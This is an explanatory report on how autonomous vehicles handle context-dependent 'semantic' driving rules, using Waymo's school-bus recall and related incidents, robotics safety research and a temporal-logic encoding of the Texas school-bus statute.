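# Semantic safety constraints for autonomous vehicles: defining context-dependent human rules and the problem of encoding them

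## How an automated vehicle uses rules

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perceive the road, predict what other road users will do and drive the vehicle without a human. Robotaxi services in several US cities, including Waymo's, run on such systems. Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

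Much of what an automated vehicle's software must get right, such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane, concerns positions, distances, speeds and boundaries. Engineers call this geometric safety. Other driving rules, called semantic safety constraints, depend on what a scene means to people. For example, a human driver stops for a school bus that is loading children even when the next lane is empty, follows a row of cones across the painted lines, and obeys a police officer over a green light. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a Tsinghua University paper on detecting violations of these constraints, describes them as "intuitive for humans but difficult to encode as explicit rules or logic". An explicit encoding here is a rule that people write as conditions and required conduct, in a form that a program can evaluate. Whether *LSRE*'s description is right depends partly on how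 the program uses the rule.

### From sensors to brakes

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, no median and a speed limit of 35 mph. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

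An automated vehicle first senses its surroundings. Cameras detect colours and lettering, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. The software combines their data into a description of the scene that gives each object, such as a large vehicle or a pedestrian, a position and a velocity. It also consults a stored high-definition map of the lanes. Waymo treats this map as another input, which acts as a kind of memory and leaves computing power free for whatever is new on the street.

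Next, the prediction stage forecasts where each road user may go over the following few seconds. For example, the bus may stay put or pull out, and a child on the kerb may cross. The planning stage then generates candidate trajectories for the car, each a sequence of future positions and speeds, and selects one. The control stage turns the selected trajectory into steering and braking. This cycle repeats many times before the car reaches the bus.

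Engineers once built these stages as separate hand-designed modules. Waymo has moved to a few large learned models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the parts of these models as exchanging both named facts, such as objects, their attributes and the elements of the road layout, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learned in training. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov defended the use of embeddings in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, arguing that nobody can simply list the variables that suffice for good driving.

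That design choice matters because a written rule can refer only to things the software represents explicitly. If the software stores a value for "the bus's red lights are flashing", a rule can test it. Such a yes-or-no statement about the scene is called a predicate. If the same information exists only as a pattern across a few hundred learned numbers, someone must train a detector to extract it before a written rule can use it. Many rules also concern order in time, such as staying stopped until the lights go off. Engineers express these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until".

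### What a stopping distance leaves out

Geometric safety is the part that engineers know how to write down. Road designers compute the distance a car needs to stop with a formula that appears in TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, from the road-design manual of the Texas Department of Transportation:

d = 1.47·V·t + 1.075·V²/a

Here d is the distance in feet, V the speed in miles per hour, t the reaction time in seconds and a the deceleration in feet per second squared; the constants account for the units. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking begins, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. TxDOT assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared. At 35 mph that gives 128.6 feet plus 117.6 feet, or about 246 feet.

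The assumptions are generous, since ordinary reaction times run from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, according to the FHWA, the federal highway agency. With a reaction time of one second, the total falls to about 169 feet. The same reasoning extends to two moving cars. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) sets out a following-distance rule that assumes the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind may still be accelerating until its response time ends and then brakes only at a comfortable rate. If the gap is large enough for that worst case, the rear car can avoid a collision whatever the front car does within the assumed limits.

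Suppose the lane past the bus on East Oltorf Street is clear for 400 feet and no forecast path crosses it. The car needs at most 246 feet, so the inequality holds and the trajectory passes the check. But V, t and a have nothing to do with buses, lights or children, so the result would be the same if the bus were a parked furniture van.

A more careful geometric planner could treat the bus as blocking its view, assume that a child might step out from behind it, and slow down enough to stop in time. At 5 mph, the formula gives a stopping distance of only 21 feet. Driving this way is sensible when passing a furniture van, but it is still a violation when passing a loading school bus, because the law requires the driver to stop and remain stopped.

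Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that on September 22, 2025, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. It also reported that this behaviour caused no collisions and that the sensors meant to detect and avoid pedestrians worked fully while cars drove past buses. This is a fair defence in geometric terms, but Waymo still recalled the software.

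### Where a rule can enter

If geometry does not supply the rule, somebody has to put it in, and there are several places to put it.

The most direct way to use a rule is as a hard limit on trajectories. The planner proposes a trajectory, and a separate check rejects it if it breaks the rule. Waymo runs such a check on board, in an independent layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer is itself AI-based, so the limit is hard only for violations the layer recognizes. If it misses the flashing lights that make a rule apply, it will accept a trajectory that breaks that rule.

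A rule can also enter as a cost. The planner gives each candidate a penalty for harsh braking, for lost time, for passing too close to a cyclist or for blocking other traffic, and selects the candidate with the lowest total. Rewards and penalties do similar work in training, where Waymo lets its driving model practise in simulation and scores what it does. The weakness is that costs trade against each other, so a rule in this form can lose. The school-bus recall has at least the look of such a trade. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, Waymo had designed its software to avoid impeding buses, and after an update in August 2025 the software sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as being in that bus's way. So the car moved. (The filing does not disclose whether the software weighs these things as numbers.)

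Or nobody writes the rule at all, and the system learns it from labelled examples. Cheng and colleagues take this route. They give one frame in ten of simulated driving to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, and record whether it judges the scene a semantic risk. Those judgments become training labels for a small, fast classifier. The classifier does not look at the images directly; it reads the internal state of a world model, a learned model that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. (The industry uses the term loosely. Waymo (2026) gives the name Waymo World Model to a simulator that generates artificial camera and lidar data.)

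The main reason not to put the question to the vision-language model during the drive is that it is slow. Cheng and colleagues give typical times of 200 to 800 milliseconds per frame or more, and a car at 35 mph covers between 10 and 41 feet in that time. Waymo also finds these models too slow for real-time control, but uses one on board for slower "hints", such as what an officer's hand signals mean at the site of a collision. In another of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire, and the hint is to turn around or take another route even though the lanes around it may be physically clear.

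An automated vehicle's map can store rules that apply at a fixed place. *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (Lippert, Glatzki and Winner, 2022) divides the road network into segments within which the rules do not change. It gives each segment four attributes: the permitted speeds, which boundaries a vehicle may cross, which kind of road user the segment is reserved for, and whether overtaking is allowed. This works very well for a speed limit or a solid line but badly for a school bus, because the duty to stop applies wherever the bus is and only while its signals are on.

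A cruder option is to keep the vehicle away from the problem by shrinking its operating domain, the roads, times and conditions in which it is designed and allowed to drive itself. In spring 2026, Waymo had no software remedy ready after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim measure, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to the recall notice from NHTSA (2026). These changes encoded the rule against driving into floods as a restriction on when and where the cars could drive.

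The last place is a person elsewhere who gives a driverless vehicle information or advice, which is called remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes it as an exchange of questions and answers in which a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones might send a question about which lane they close. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and the driving system could use or reject their advice. How much the cars depend on this is unclear. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that its system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. But Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that when the senator's staff asked seven companies how often their operators step in, none would give a figure.

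On East Oltorf Street, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a prompt to remote assistance asking "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Michigan replied "No". According to the NTSB, the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The question was a predicate in plain English, and one wrong truth value from the agent was enough to make the car break a rule it had been following.

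### Where the rules come from

Human driving rules come from several sources. Some are statutes, such as the Texas Transportation Code's requirement that drivers stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus that is showing its signals. Others come from an international treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, or from national handbooks such as the UK Highway Code. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues tried recasting rules from the Convention and the Highway Code in a fixed pattern: IF these conditions hold, you MUST do this, UNLESS one of these exceptions applies. The harder problem was that the source texts are full of phrases such as "slow down", with no speed given, and "when it is safe to do so", which human readers interpret for themselves.

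Lippert and colleagues separate rules that hold everywhere, such as avoiding collisions, from local rules that exist only because of a particular sign or marking. Temporary devices, such as cones and closure signs, are difficult because they may have gone up only an hour ago. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. It also lists seven events on one day in May in which its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

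Police officers, flaggers and crossing guards also have authority on the road, and their gestures can override a light or a sign. Much of driving depends on practice that nobody has written down, so a programmer has no text to start from. Human drivers coordinate through social cues and implicit norms, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and a car that follows only the formal rules may struggle to negotiate with them.

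### What a recall is

Much of the public evidence about these rules comes from recalls, which need not involve returning a car to a workshop. US law requires a manufacturer that finds an unreasonable safety risk, or a breach of a federal standard, to notify the vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and correct the problem. NHTSA (2016) made explicit in its guidance on automated technologies that it counts software as vehicle equipment. As the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) explains in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, an update sent over the air to fix a safety problem is therefore a recall, but an update that improves an already reasonably safe system is not.

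In the school-bus case, Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025, before its safety board decided on a recall on December 2 and the company filed the report on December 10. By filing such a recall, a company admits that a safety defect existed, but the recall is weaker evidence that the defect is gone. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

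The regulator has yet to determine why. But the rule is among the clearest in traffic law, and the company owns every affected car and can update them all within two weeks. If violations continued anyway, two questions need answers. The first is what defines a semantic safety constraint, so that the school bus rule counts as one and the 246 feet does not. The second is what "difficult to encode" means. It might mean that encoding the rule is laborious because it requires a long list of conditions, which enough engineers could finish. It might mean that encoding it is impossible because no finite list would ever be complete. Or the rule might be encodable only in a way that makes the car drive unacceptably. For example, a car that stops for every large yellow vehicle with a flashing lamp might never pass a loading school bus, but it would spend much of its day stopped behind road-repair trucks.

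## What makes a driving constraint semantic

Cheng and colleagues define semantic safety constraints as "context-dependent human rules that dictate whether a state is socially acceptable or unsafe". They then restate the idea with two quantities. The label y_t is 1 if the driving state at time t violates a semantic constraint, and 0 if it does not. The risk r_t is the probability of such a violation, and a function g has to estimate it from o_t, the sensor observation at that moment:

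r_t = g(o_t)

This gives a machine-learning project a target, but it is a weak definition. "Semantic" could describe how a car recognises that a rule applies or where the rule comes from. "Socially acceptable" is not the opposite of "unsafe". The function g receives only the present observation, although a driver at a school bus must stop and then remain stopped. Somebody also has to decide the true value of y_t before anyone can train or test a system against it.

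### Recognition or origin

Calling a driving constraint "semantic" could mean that people chose the rule or that the car must interpret its surroundings to apply it. A speed limit is semantic only in the first sense, because people choose the limit but a program can check it by comparing it with the car's speed. Avoiding a flooded road is semantic only in the second. Deep water will stall a car whether or not the law forbids driving into it, but the car has to recognise that the flat, shiny surface ahead is water.

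The Tsinghua wording contains both ideas, since "human rules" concerns origin and "context-dependent" concerns recognition. Its examples (emergency vehicles, construction zones, school buses) fit both readings, so they don't show which one is meant. Recognition is the more useful reading because the difficulty of encoding starts there. A rule that only compares two numbers is easy to encode, regardless of who invented it.

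A swap test, introduced here, makes this reading exact. The test keeps the position, size and speed of everything in the scene fixed, along with the stored map, and changes only what the things are or what they signal. If such a change can alter whether the car's conduct is acceptable, the constraint is semantic. Let x be the geometry, m the meanings, and C(x, m) a function that equals 1 when the conduct satisfies the constraint. The constraint is geometric if C(x, m) = C(x, m′) for every x and every pair of meanings m and m′, and semantic otherwise. For example, the duty to stop for the loading school bus on East Oltorf Street disappears if the bus is replaced with a furniture van of the same size. By contrast, replacing the car ahead with a taxi that has the same dimensions and brakes doesn't change the safe following distance.

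### Cups of water and school buses

Roboticists also use the term in the recognition sense. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a robot arm carrying a cup of water across a table. The arm should not pass over a laptop, even though the space above it is empty, because the water may spill. The same path is fine if the arm is carrying a dry sponge.

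Their system first builds a three-dimensional map from camera images and labels each object in it. For each object, a language model identifies what would be unsafe given what the gripper is holding. Its output can include forbidden spatial relations such as "laptop, above", cautions about speed, and limits on tilting. The software turns "laptop, above" into a smooth shape that encloses the laptop and the space over it. A filter running 45 times a second then changes each command only as much as needed to keep the gripper out of that shape. In trials with a cup of water, a laptop and some books, the arm broke at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps with no filter, in 41.9% with a geometry-only filter, and in none with the full filter.

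The zero measures only compliance with the language model's own list of constraints, so it is less impressive than it looks. On a separate test set of more than 50 constraints, the better of two prompting methods found 99% of the true constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were true. False constraints of this kind can make a car stop behind every yellow repair truck. The team kept adjusting the prompt until they were satisfied with the accuracy.

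The robot arm shows that a semantic constraint can end up as a geometric one. Once the software has drawn the shape above the laptop, the check is an ordinary inequality. So "semantic" describes how a system arrives at a limit.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses "semantic" for common-sense safety constraints that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate", such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove. Whether an action is appropriate depends largely on which robot is acting. Grasping a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table. The team released a set of test questions called ASIMOV and had AI models generate "constitutions", safety rules in ordinary English that a robot's model reads before it acts.

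Later versions of ASIMOV extend the idea. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0 as a test of physical safety. The test draws on hospital injury reports, includes limits such as how much a robot can lift, and shows videos in which a model must pick the last moment when someone could have prevented an injury. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which also tests whether a model asks for human help when it is uncertain. The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street did ask for help, but it made no difference.

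Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* lists semantic, physical and operational safety as separate layers of protection. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) disputes such a clean separation between semantic and physical safety, and places them on a spectrum with two axes, which are how much the judgment depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. Context dependence suits driving well, but time to harm suits it badly. A blanket on a space heater may take a while to catch fire, whereas a child who steps out from behind a school bus can be in front of a passing car within a second.

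A larger difference between the kitchen and the road is that the robot's constraints follow from consequences. If the cup has a tight lid, the robot no longer has a reason to avoid the laptop, so the constraint no longer applies. On the road, the duty to stop for a school bus continues after the last child has boarded, for as long as the signals are on, because the statute ties it to the signals and not to the danger on that occasion. Some road constraints do follow from consequences, such as keeping out of floods and away from burning vehicles. But the Tsinghua examples mostly rest on authority, and a definition borrowed from robotics does not account for authority, the people a duty binds, or the signal that ends it.

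### Seven constraints sorted

Applied to some common cases, the swap test gives these results:

| Constraint | What changes while the geometry stays fixed | Does the verdict change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap to the car ahead | A private car becomes a taxi with the same brakes | No | Geometric |
| Speed limit stored in the map | Any vehicle nearby becomes another of the same size | No | Geometric check of a human rule |
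| Stopped school bus | The bus becomes a furniture van | Yes | Semantic |
| Lane closed by cones | The cones become boxes that fell off a lorry | Yes | Semantic |
| Approaching ambulance | Its siren and lights go off | Yes | Semantic |
| Solid line beside a double-parked van | The van is waiting in a queue instead | Possibly, through an exception | Geometric rule, semantic exception |
| Flooded road | The water becomes a wet road surface | Yes | Semantic, even without a human rule |

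Taken strictly, the test would make even the minimum gap semantic, since nobody needs to keep a safe distance behind a drifting plastic bag. Engineers get round this by classifying the thing ahead once, as a solid object or a vehicle, and then applying the rule using only distance and speed. This supports the spectrum that Sinha and colleagues describe, since all driving rules depend on meaning, but to different degrees.

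Speed limits vary in how much the car has to interpret. If the limit is stored in the map, the car compares its speed with that number. A temporary sign in a construction zone is not in the map, so the car has to read it and work out which lanes it covers. A limit that applies only when children are present requires the car to recognise children.

A lane closure is less geometric than its physical cones make it look. The space between two cones is often wide enough for a car. A planner that handles only shapes treats a row of cones as small obstacles with usable gaps, and Waymo's cars drove through such gaps in the San Francisco Bay Area. If boxes had fallen off a lorry in the same places, driving carefully between them might be reasonable. Human drivers treat the row of cones as a wall but ignore a stack of the same cones on the verge.

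Whether drivers must pull over for an ambulance depends on its signals. They need not do so for one returning to its station with its lights and siren off. Drivers often hear a siren before they see the ambulance, but the model that labels scenes for Cheng and colleagues receives only four camera images and the car's own state, with no sound. The required response is also not precisely defined, since on a narrow street the most helpful thing may be to keep going until there is somewhere to pull over.

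A solid line is a geometric constraint once the map records it as a boundary that vehicles may not cross. Deciding whether to pass a stopped van is semantic because it depends on why the van has stopped. A van whose driver is unloading parcels and a van waiting for a red light can have the same position, size and speed, but only the first gives the car behind a reason to go round. Whether that reason justifies crossing the line depends on how the rules rank against each other, which swapping one van for the other cannot reveal.

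### Unsafe and unacceptable

Safety, acceptability to other people, and lawfulness are separate properties of how a car drives. The Waymo car that slowed for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on too early may have put nobody in danger, but its conduct was still unacceptable. A car that drives into deep water on an empty road at night is unsafe, even though it offends nobody. Crossing a solid line to pass a double-parked van may be safe and acceptable to everyone on the street, yet against the law.

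Robotics research mostly distinguishes safety from acceptability. Sermanet and colleagues measure "desirability", which they call subjective and broader than safety because it includes people's preferences as well as injuries. Sinha and colleagues classify conflicts with human values separately from contextual hazards and point out that a robot can feel unsafe to people even if it never causes a hazard. *Safe-SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that move among people, aims to ensure both social compliance and safety, which suggests that they are different properties.

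Automotive engineers have an older concept that joins the two more carefully, called the "safety of the intended functionality". It is the subject of ISO 21448, which the international standards body ISO published in 2022. The standard covers cars that behave hazardously even though nothing has broken, for instance because the designers' specification left out an uncommon road sign. An earlier series of standards covers hazards from malfunctions. Waymo's school-bus recall fits the description in ISO 21448, since no part had failed.

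ISO (2022) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Under these definitions, society sets the threshold, but only for risks of harm.

The scheme explains a lot. A company might argue that one slow pass by a stopped school bus adds almost no risk, and an assessor could answer that over thousands of such passes, a child would eventually step out. But the scheme does not explain why, while the stop arm is still out, a driver has the same duty to wait even when the children are all inside and the risk is lower.

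All this is a lot to ask of a single y_t. A label of 1 does not record whether the car endangered someone, broke a law or merely behaved in a way that people would resent, and the remedies differ. An engineer would do better with a separate label for each constraint and for each of the three properties. (How to measure acceptability, perhaps against a careful and competent driver, is a hard problem of its own.)

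### Duties that depend on the past

Suppose the cameras show a school bus 40 feet ahead with its red lights flashing, and the car is moving at 5 mph. The car is obeying the law if it is slowing from 35 mph to a stop, but breaking it if it stopped a moment ago and is now pulling away. The images and speed are the same in both cases, so a function that receives only those cannot judge both correctly. An acceleration reading would help here, but it would not help when a lorry passes between the car and the bus and hides the lights for two seconds, because the car must remain stopped even though the current image shows no signal.

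ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the environment and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. Whether a driver remained stopped can be judged only from a scenario. Some robotics tests now reflect this distinction. *From Words to Safety* (2025), on robot navigation, counts a run as semantically safe only if the robot respects its constraints along the entire trajectory. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 1,092 snapshot tasks and a separate track of 540 trajectory tasks.

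The Tsinghua system itself departs from the formula r_t = g(o_t). When the vision-language model labels a frame, it receives its own previous judgment and a record of how the car has moved since then. The world model carries an internal state from one frame to the next. A smoothing step then keeps the previous label whenever the new score falls in an uncertain band. A more faithful formula would be

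r_t = g(o_0, o_1, …, o_t)

with the whole history of observations on the right. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a label stays roughly valid over each ten-frame window, which lasts one second at their frame rate. A car at 35 mph covers about 51 feet in a second, and a stop arm can begin to swing out at any point along the way.

A subtler problem is that their hand-made annotations mark when a duty begins rather than when it is breached. To measure how early the system warns, the team marked the onset of each hazardous event. For a school bus, the onset is the instant the bus activates its stop sign. For an emergency vehicle, it is the moment the vehicle first becomes visible within 30 metres. Nobody has violated anything at that instant, and a driver who is braking smoothly to a stop is fulfilling the duty. A warning system can reasonably react to the start of a duty, but y_t is defined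 to mark a breach.

### Who decides the true value

The Tsinghua system treats the vision-language model's outputs as the true values during training, so a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the model's mistakes.

At DeepMind, Sermanet and colleagues used human voting to determine which label people prefer, while Jindal and colleagues collected answers from five raters for each injury scenario and discarded the scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. For videos, they required 60% agreement and a standard deviation below one second in the moments raters chose for intervening. This filtering leaves test questions with clear answers, but it removes the borderline cases, and five people might well disagree about a double-parked van.

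In the school bus case, the Texas statute fixes the condition and whether the lights were flashing is a matter of fact, so the answer doesn't depend on the judgment of a model or a panel of raters. The remote agent in Michigan who answered "No" was wrong. The van case may have no such fact, because a police officer, a judge and the drivers stuck behind the van could all reach different conclusions about going round it. The answer can also vary by place. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one universal constitution because rules need adapting to different legal, cultural and administrative settings. Who decides y_t therefore has to be settled separately for each constraint.

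### A working definition

This definition is the report's own synthesis. A semantic safety constraint is a rule about driving conduct whose application depends on what something in the scene is or signals. A full statement of the rule has six parts. The last column gives these parts for a flagger, a worker who controls traffic at a construction site with a paddle that reads "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other.

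| Part | What it fixes | A flagger's stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What makes the duty begin | The flagger shows the stop face to a lane of traffic |
| Addressee | Who has the duty | Drivers approaching in that lane, except site vehicles that the flagger is letting in |
| Required conduct | What those drivers must do | Brake to a stop short of the flagger, and stay there |
| Release condition | What ends the duty | The flagger shows the slow face or waves the driver on |
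| Exceptions | When the duty gives way | A police officer at the site orders the driver to move |
| Source of authority | Why the duty binds, and whose word settles a dispute | The traffic law that makes a flagger's directions binding |

Here, "trigger" means the start of a duty, whereas ISO uses the similar phrase "triggering condition" for a circumstance that sets off a weakness in the car's own system. For a flooded road, the last row would name the physical danger itself, because no official has to forbid anything.

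With the six parts in place, y_t can have an exact meaning. Let D_t be 1 while the duty is in force and 0 otherwise:

D_t = 1 if the trigger is present at time t, or if D_{t−1} = 1 and the release condition has not occurred at time t.

The car is in violation (y_t = 1) when D_t = 1, the car is an addressee, no exception applies and the car does not do what the rule requires. A car that is braking to a stop in good time is not in violation, because braking to a stop is what the rule requires. If the flagger turns to talk to a lorry driver and the paddle swings edge-on, the cameras capture neither the stop face nor the slow face. D_t then keeps its previous value, and the car stays where it is.

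The formula is only as reliable as its yes-or-no inputs, and authority is the hardest to determine from a camera. At the end of a shift, a worker may carry the paddle back to a truck with the stop face towards traffic. In a single image, this can look identical to an order to stop.

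## Writing the school-bus rule as a formula

The school-bus rule is the best candidate for explicit encoding because a legislature has already written it down. The text runs to about 200 words, excluding penalties, and specifies a trigger, the required conduct, a release condition and some exceptions. If programmers cannot encode this rule, they are unlikely to succeed with rules for flaggers or double-parked vans.

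### The Texas statute

The rule is section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. It applies to a driver who approaches a school bus, from in front or behind, when the bus has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is operating its visual signal, the driver must stop before reaching the bus. The signal can be flashing red lights or a stop sign, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's notice *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018). The driver must then wait until the bus starts moving again, the bus driver signals to go ahead, or the visual signal ends.

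Drivers are exempt only on a highway with separate roadways, where they need not stop for a bus on the other roadway. If the highway is also controlled-access, such as a freeway, they also need not stop for a bus in a loading zone at a place where pedestrians may not cross. Texas law treats roadways as separate only if they are divided by a space where nobody may drive, a physical barrier, or a clearly indicated section built to impede traffic, and a left-turn lane alone is not enough.

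Other sections of the same chapter would be harder to program because their conditions are harder to check than flashing lights. A driver who comes up on the right of a stopped streetcar must wait until the passengers getting off have reached "a place of safety", and drivers must pull over on the "immediate approach" of an ambulance. But the school-bus section sets no minimum stopping distance. It only requires the driver to stop "before reaching" the bus, while the streetcar section requires at least five feet.

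Drivers can break a rule even when its wording is clear. Texas DPS reported that Texas Highway Patrol troopers issued 1,394 citations and 685 warnings for passing stopped school buses in 2017 and part of 2018.

### The same bus in California and New York

On East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes each way and no median, an oncoming driver must stop for the bus. The Waymo car's conduct would have been lawful on an identical street in California, because section 22454 of that state's Vehicle Code exempts drivers who meet a bus on the other side of a highway with two or more lanes each way.

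New York is stricter than Texas. Section 1174 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law has no exemption for divided highways, so an oncoming driver must stop even with a median in between. The states also differ on when a stopped driver may proceed. New York's section lists the bus moving off and a signal from the bus driver or a police officer, but not the lights going off. The Texas section lists the lights going off but not a signal from a police officer.

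The variation between states is only a minor problem for explicit encoding, because an automated vehicle can determine which state it is in and a program can store a different exemption for each. It is arguably worse for a system that learns from labelled images, because two identical pictures can need opposite labels in different states.

### From statute to formula

The first step is to list the predicates.

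| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| loading | The bus has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student |
| signal | The bus is operating its red lights or stop sign |
| approaching | The car is heading towards the bus, from either direction, and has not reached it |
| exempt | The highway has separate roadways, and either the bus is on the other one or the loading-zone exemption applies |
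| held | The car is standing short of the bus, or slowing to a stop there |
| moving | The bus is in motion again |
| waved | The bus driver has signalled the car to go ahead |

The rule then fits on one line:

G( (loading ∧ signal ∧ approaching ∧ ¬exempt) → (held W (moving ∨ waved ∨ ¬signal)) )

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". G ("globally") means "always", so the arrow must hold at every moment of the drive. W ("weak until") means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. The whole formula means that whenever a school bus is loading with its signal on, and the car is approaching and not exempt, the car stops and stays stopped until the bus moves, its driver waves, or the signal ends.

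The formula uses "until" to keep the duty to stand still in force after the left side becomes false. "Loading" arguably becomes false once the last child has sat down, but the duty continues while the signal is on. A formula that required the car to stand still only while the left side is true could therefore end the duty too early.

The formula needs some repairs before it will work. Suppose the bus driver waves the car on and then lowers the hand. The car has rolled two feet, the lights are still flashing, and "waved" is false again. Every part of the trigger is true, so a new duty begins and the car must stop. The cure is an operator that looks backwards. Temporal logic has one called "since", written S, and the predicate becomes:

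waved = signal S hand

Here "hand" is true only while the driver is gesturing, and the whole expression means that the signal has stayed on since the driver gestured. It remains true while the car pulls away. (The formula for D_t in the working definition needs the same repair for a flagger who waves a driver on while still showing the stop face.)

Flashing lights cause a smaller problem, because a flashing lamp is dark for part of every cycle. If "signal" meant "a red lamp is lit in this image", the duty would end between two flashes. Metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators, can handle this:

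signal = O[0,2](lamp lit) ∨ (stop arm out)

O means "once", so the first part is true if a lamp was lit at some point in the last two seconds. The two-second window is an engineer's choice with no basis in the statute.

A harder case is a bus that switches on its red lights when the car is already close. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) handles the same problem at German traffic lights by forbidding a car to cross on yellow only if it can stop without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 35 mph, braking at that rate takes about 100 feet. The Texas section has no such allowance. Adding one would make the formula differ from the law, but without one, a car can be certain to comply only if it slows down for every school bus that might be about to stop.

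The formula also unintentionally settles whether a car that has stopped for the bus may turn into a side street while it waits. A court would have to decide whether the turn counts as proceeding, but under the formula it is a violation because "held" becomes false.

### Four scenes

In the first scene, on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road. All four parts of the trigger were true when the car arrived. It stopped, so "held" was true. Then it pulled away while the bus was stationary, the stop arms were still out, and the driver had not waved. The formula became false as soon as the car started moving again, before it reached the bus. A monitor with the right inputs could have raised an alarm while there was still time to brake.

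The car must still stop if there is a centre turn lane between it and the bus. Under the statute, a left-turn lane does not make separate roadways, so "exempt" is false, even though the two directions of traffic are further apart and a driver might reasonably wonder whether the rule still applies.

If the road has a raised median instead of a turn lane, "exempt" is true and the formula does not require an oncoming car to stop. It still requires a car behind the bus to stop, because that car is on the same roadway. A good map can show whether the road has a turn lane or a median long before the car gets there. In New York, the program would have to ignore this distinction, because a median does not exempt oncoming cars there.

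In the last scene, a bus stops to load and breaks down with its red lights stuck on. Here the choice of "until" determines whether the car complies. Logicians also use a strong version, written U, which additionally requires the event on its right to happen eventually. If the bus never moves, its driver never waves and the lights never go off, "held U release" is false however long the car waits. The car would then break the rule because of a fault in the bus. With the weak version, the formula stays true as long as the car stays stopped.

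The difference also matters when nothing has broken down. Engineers usually check formulas against finite recordings. If a recording ends while the children are still boarding, the strong version counts as violated even though the car did everything right.

Weak "until" is therefore the better translation, but it leaves the car stopped behind the broken-down bus indefinitely. The statute allows the car to pass if the bus driver waves it on. If the bus had broken down on its way to the depot, "loading" would be false and the car would have no duty to stop, though the lights might look the same in a camera image.

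### Overtaking, emergency lanes and stop signs

Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a computer program in 1986, but similar work on traffic law came much later. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalised part of the German overtaking rule in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They divided the work into "codification", writing the rule in logic with its key terms left undefined, and "concretisation", defining those terms using positions and speeds. They found that the main difficulty was in concretisation.

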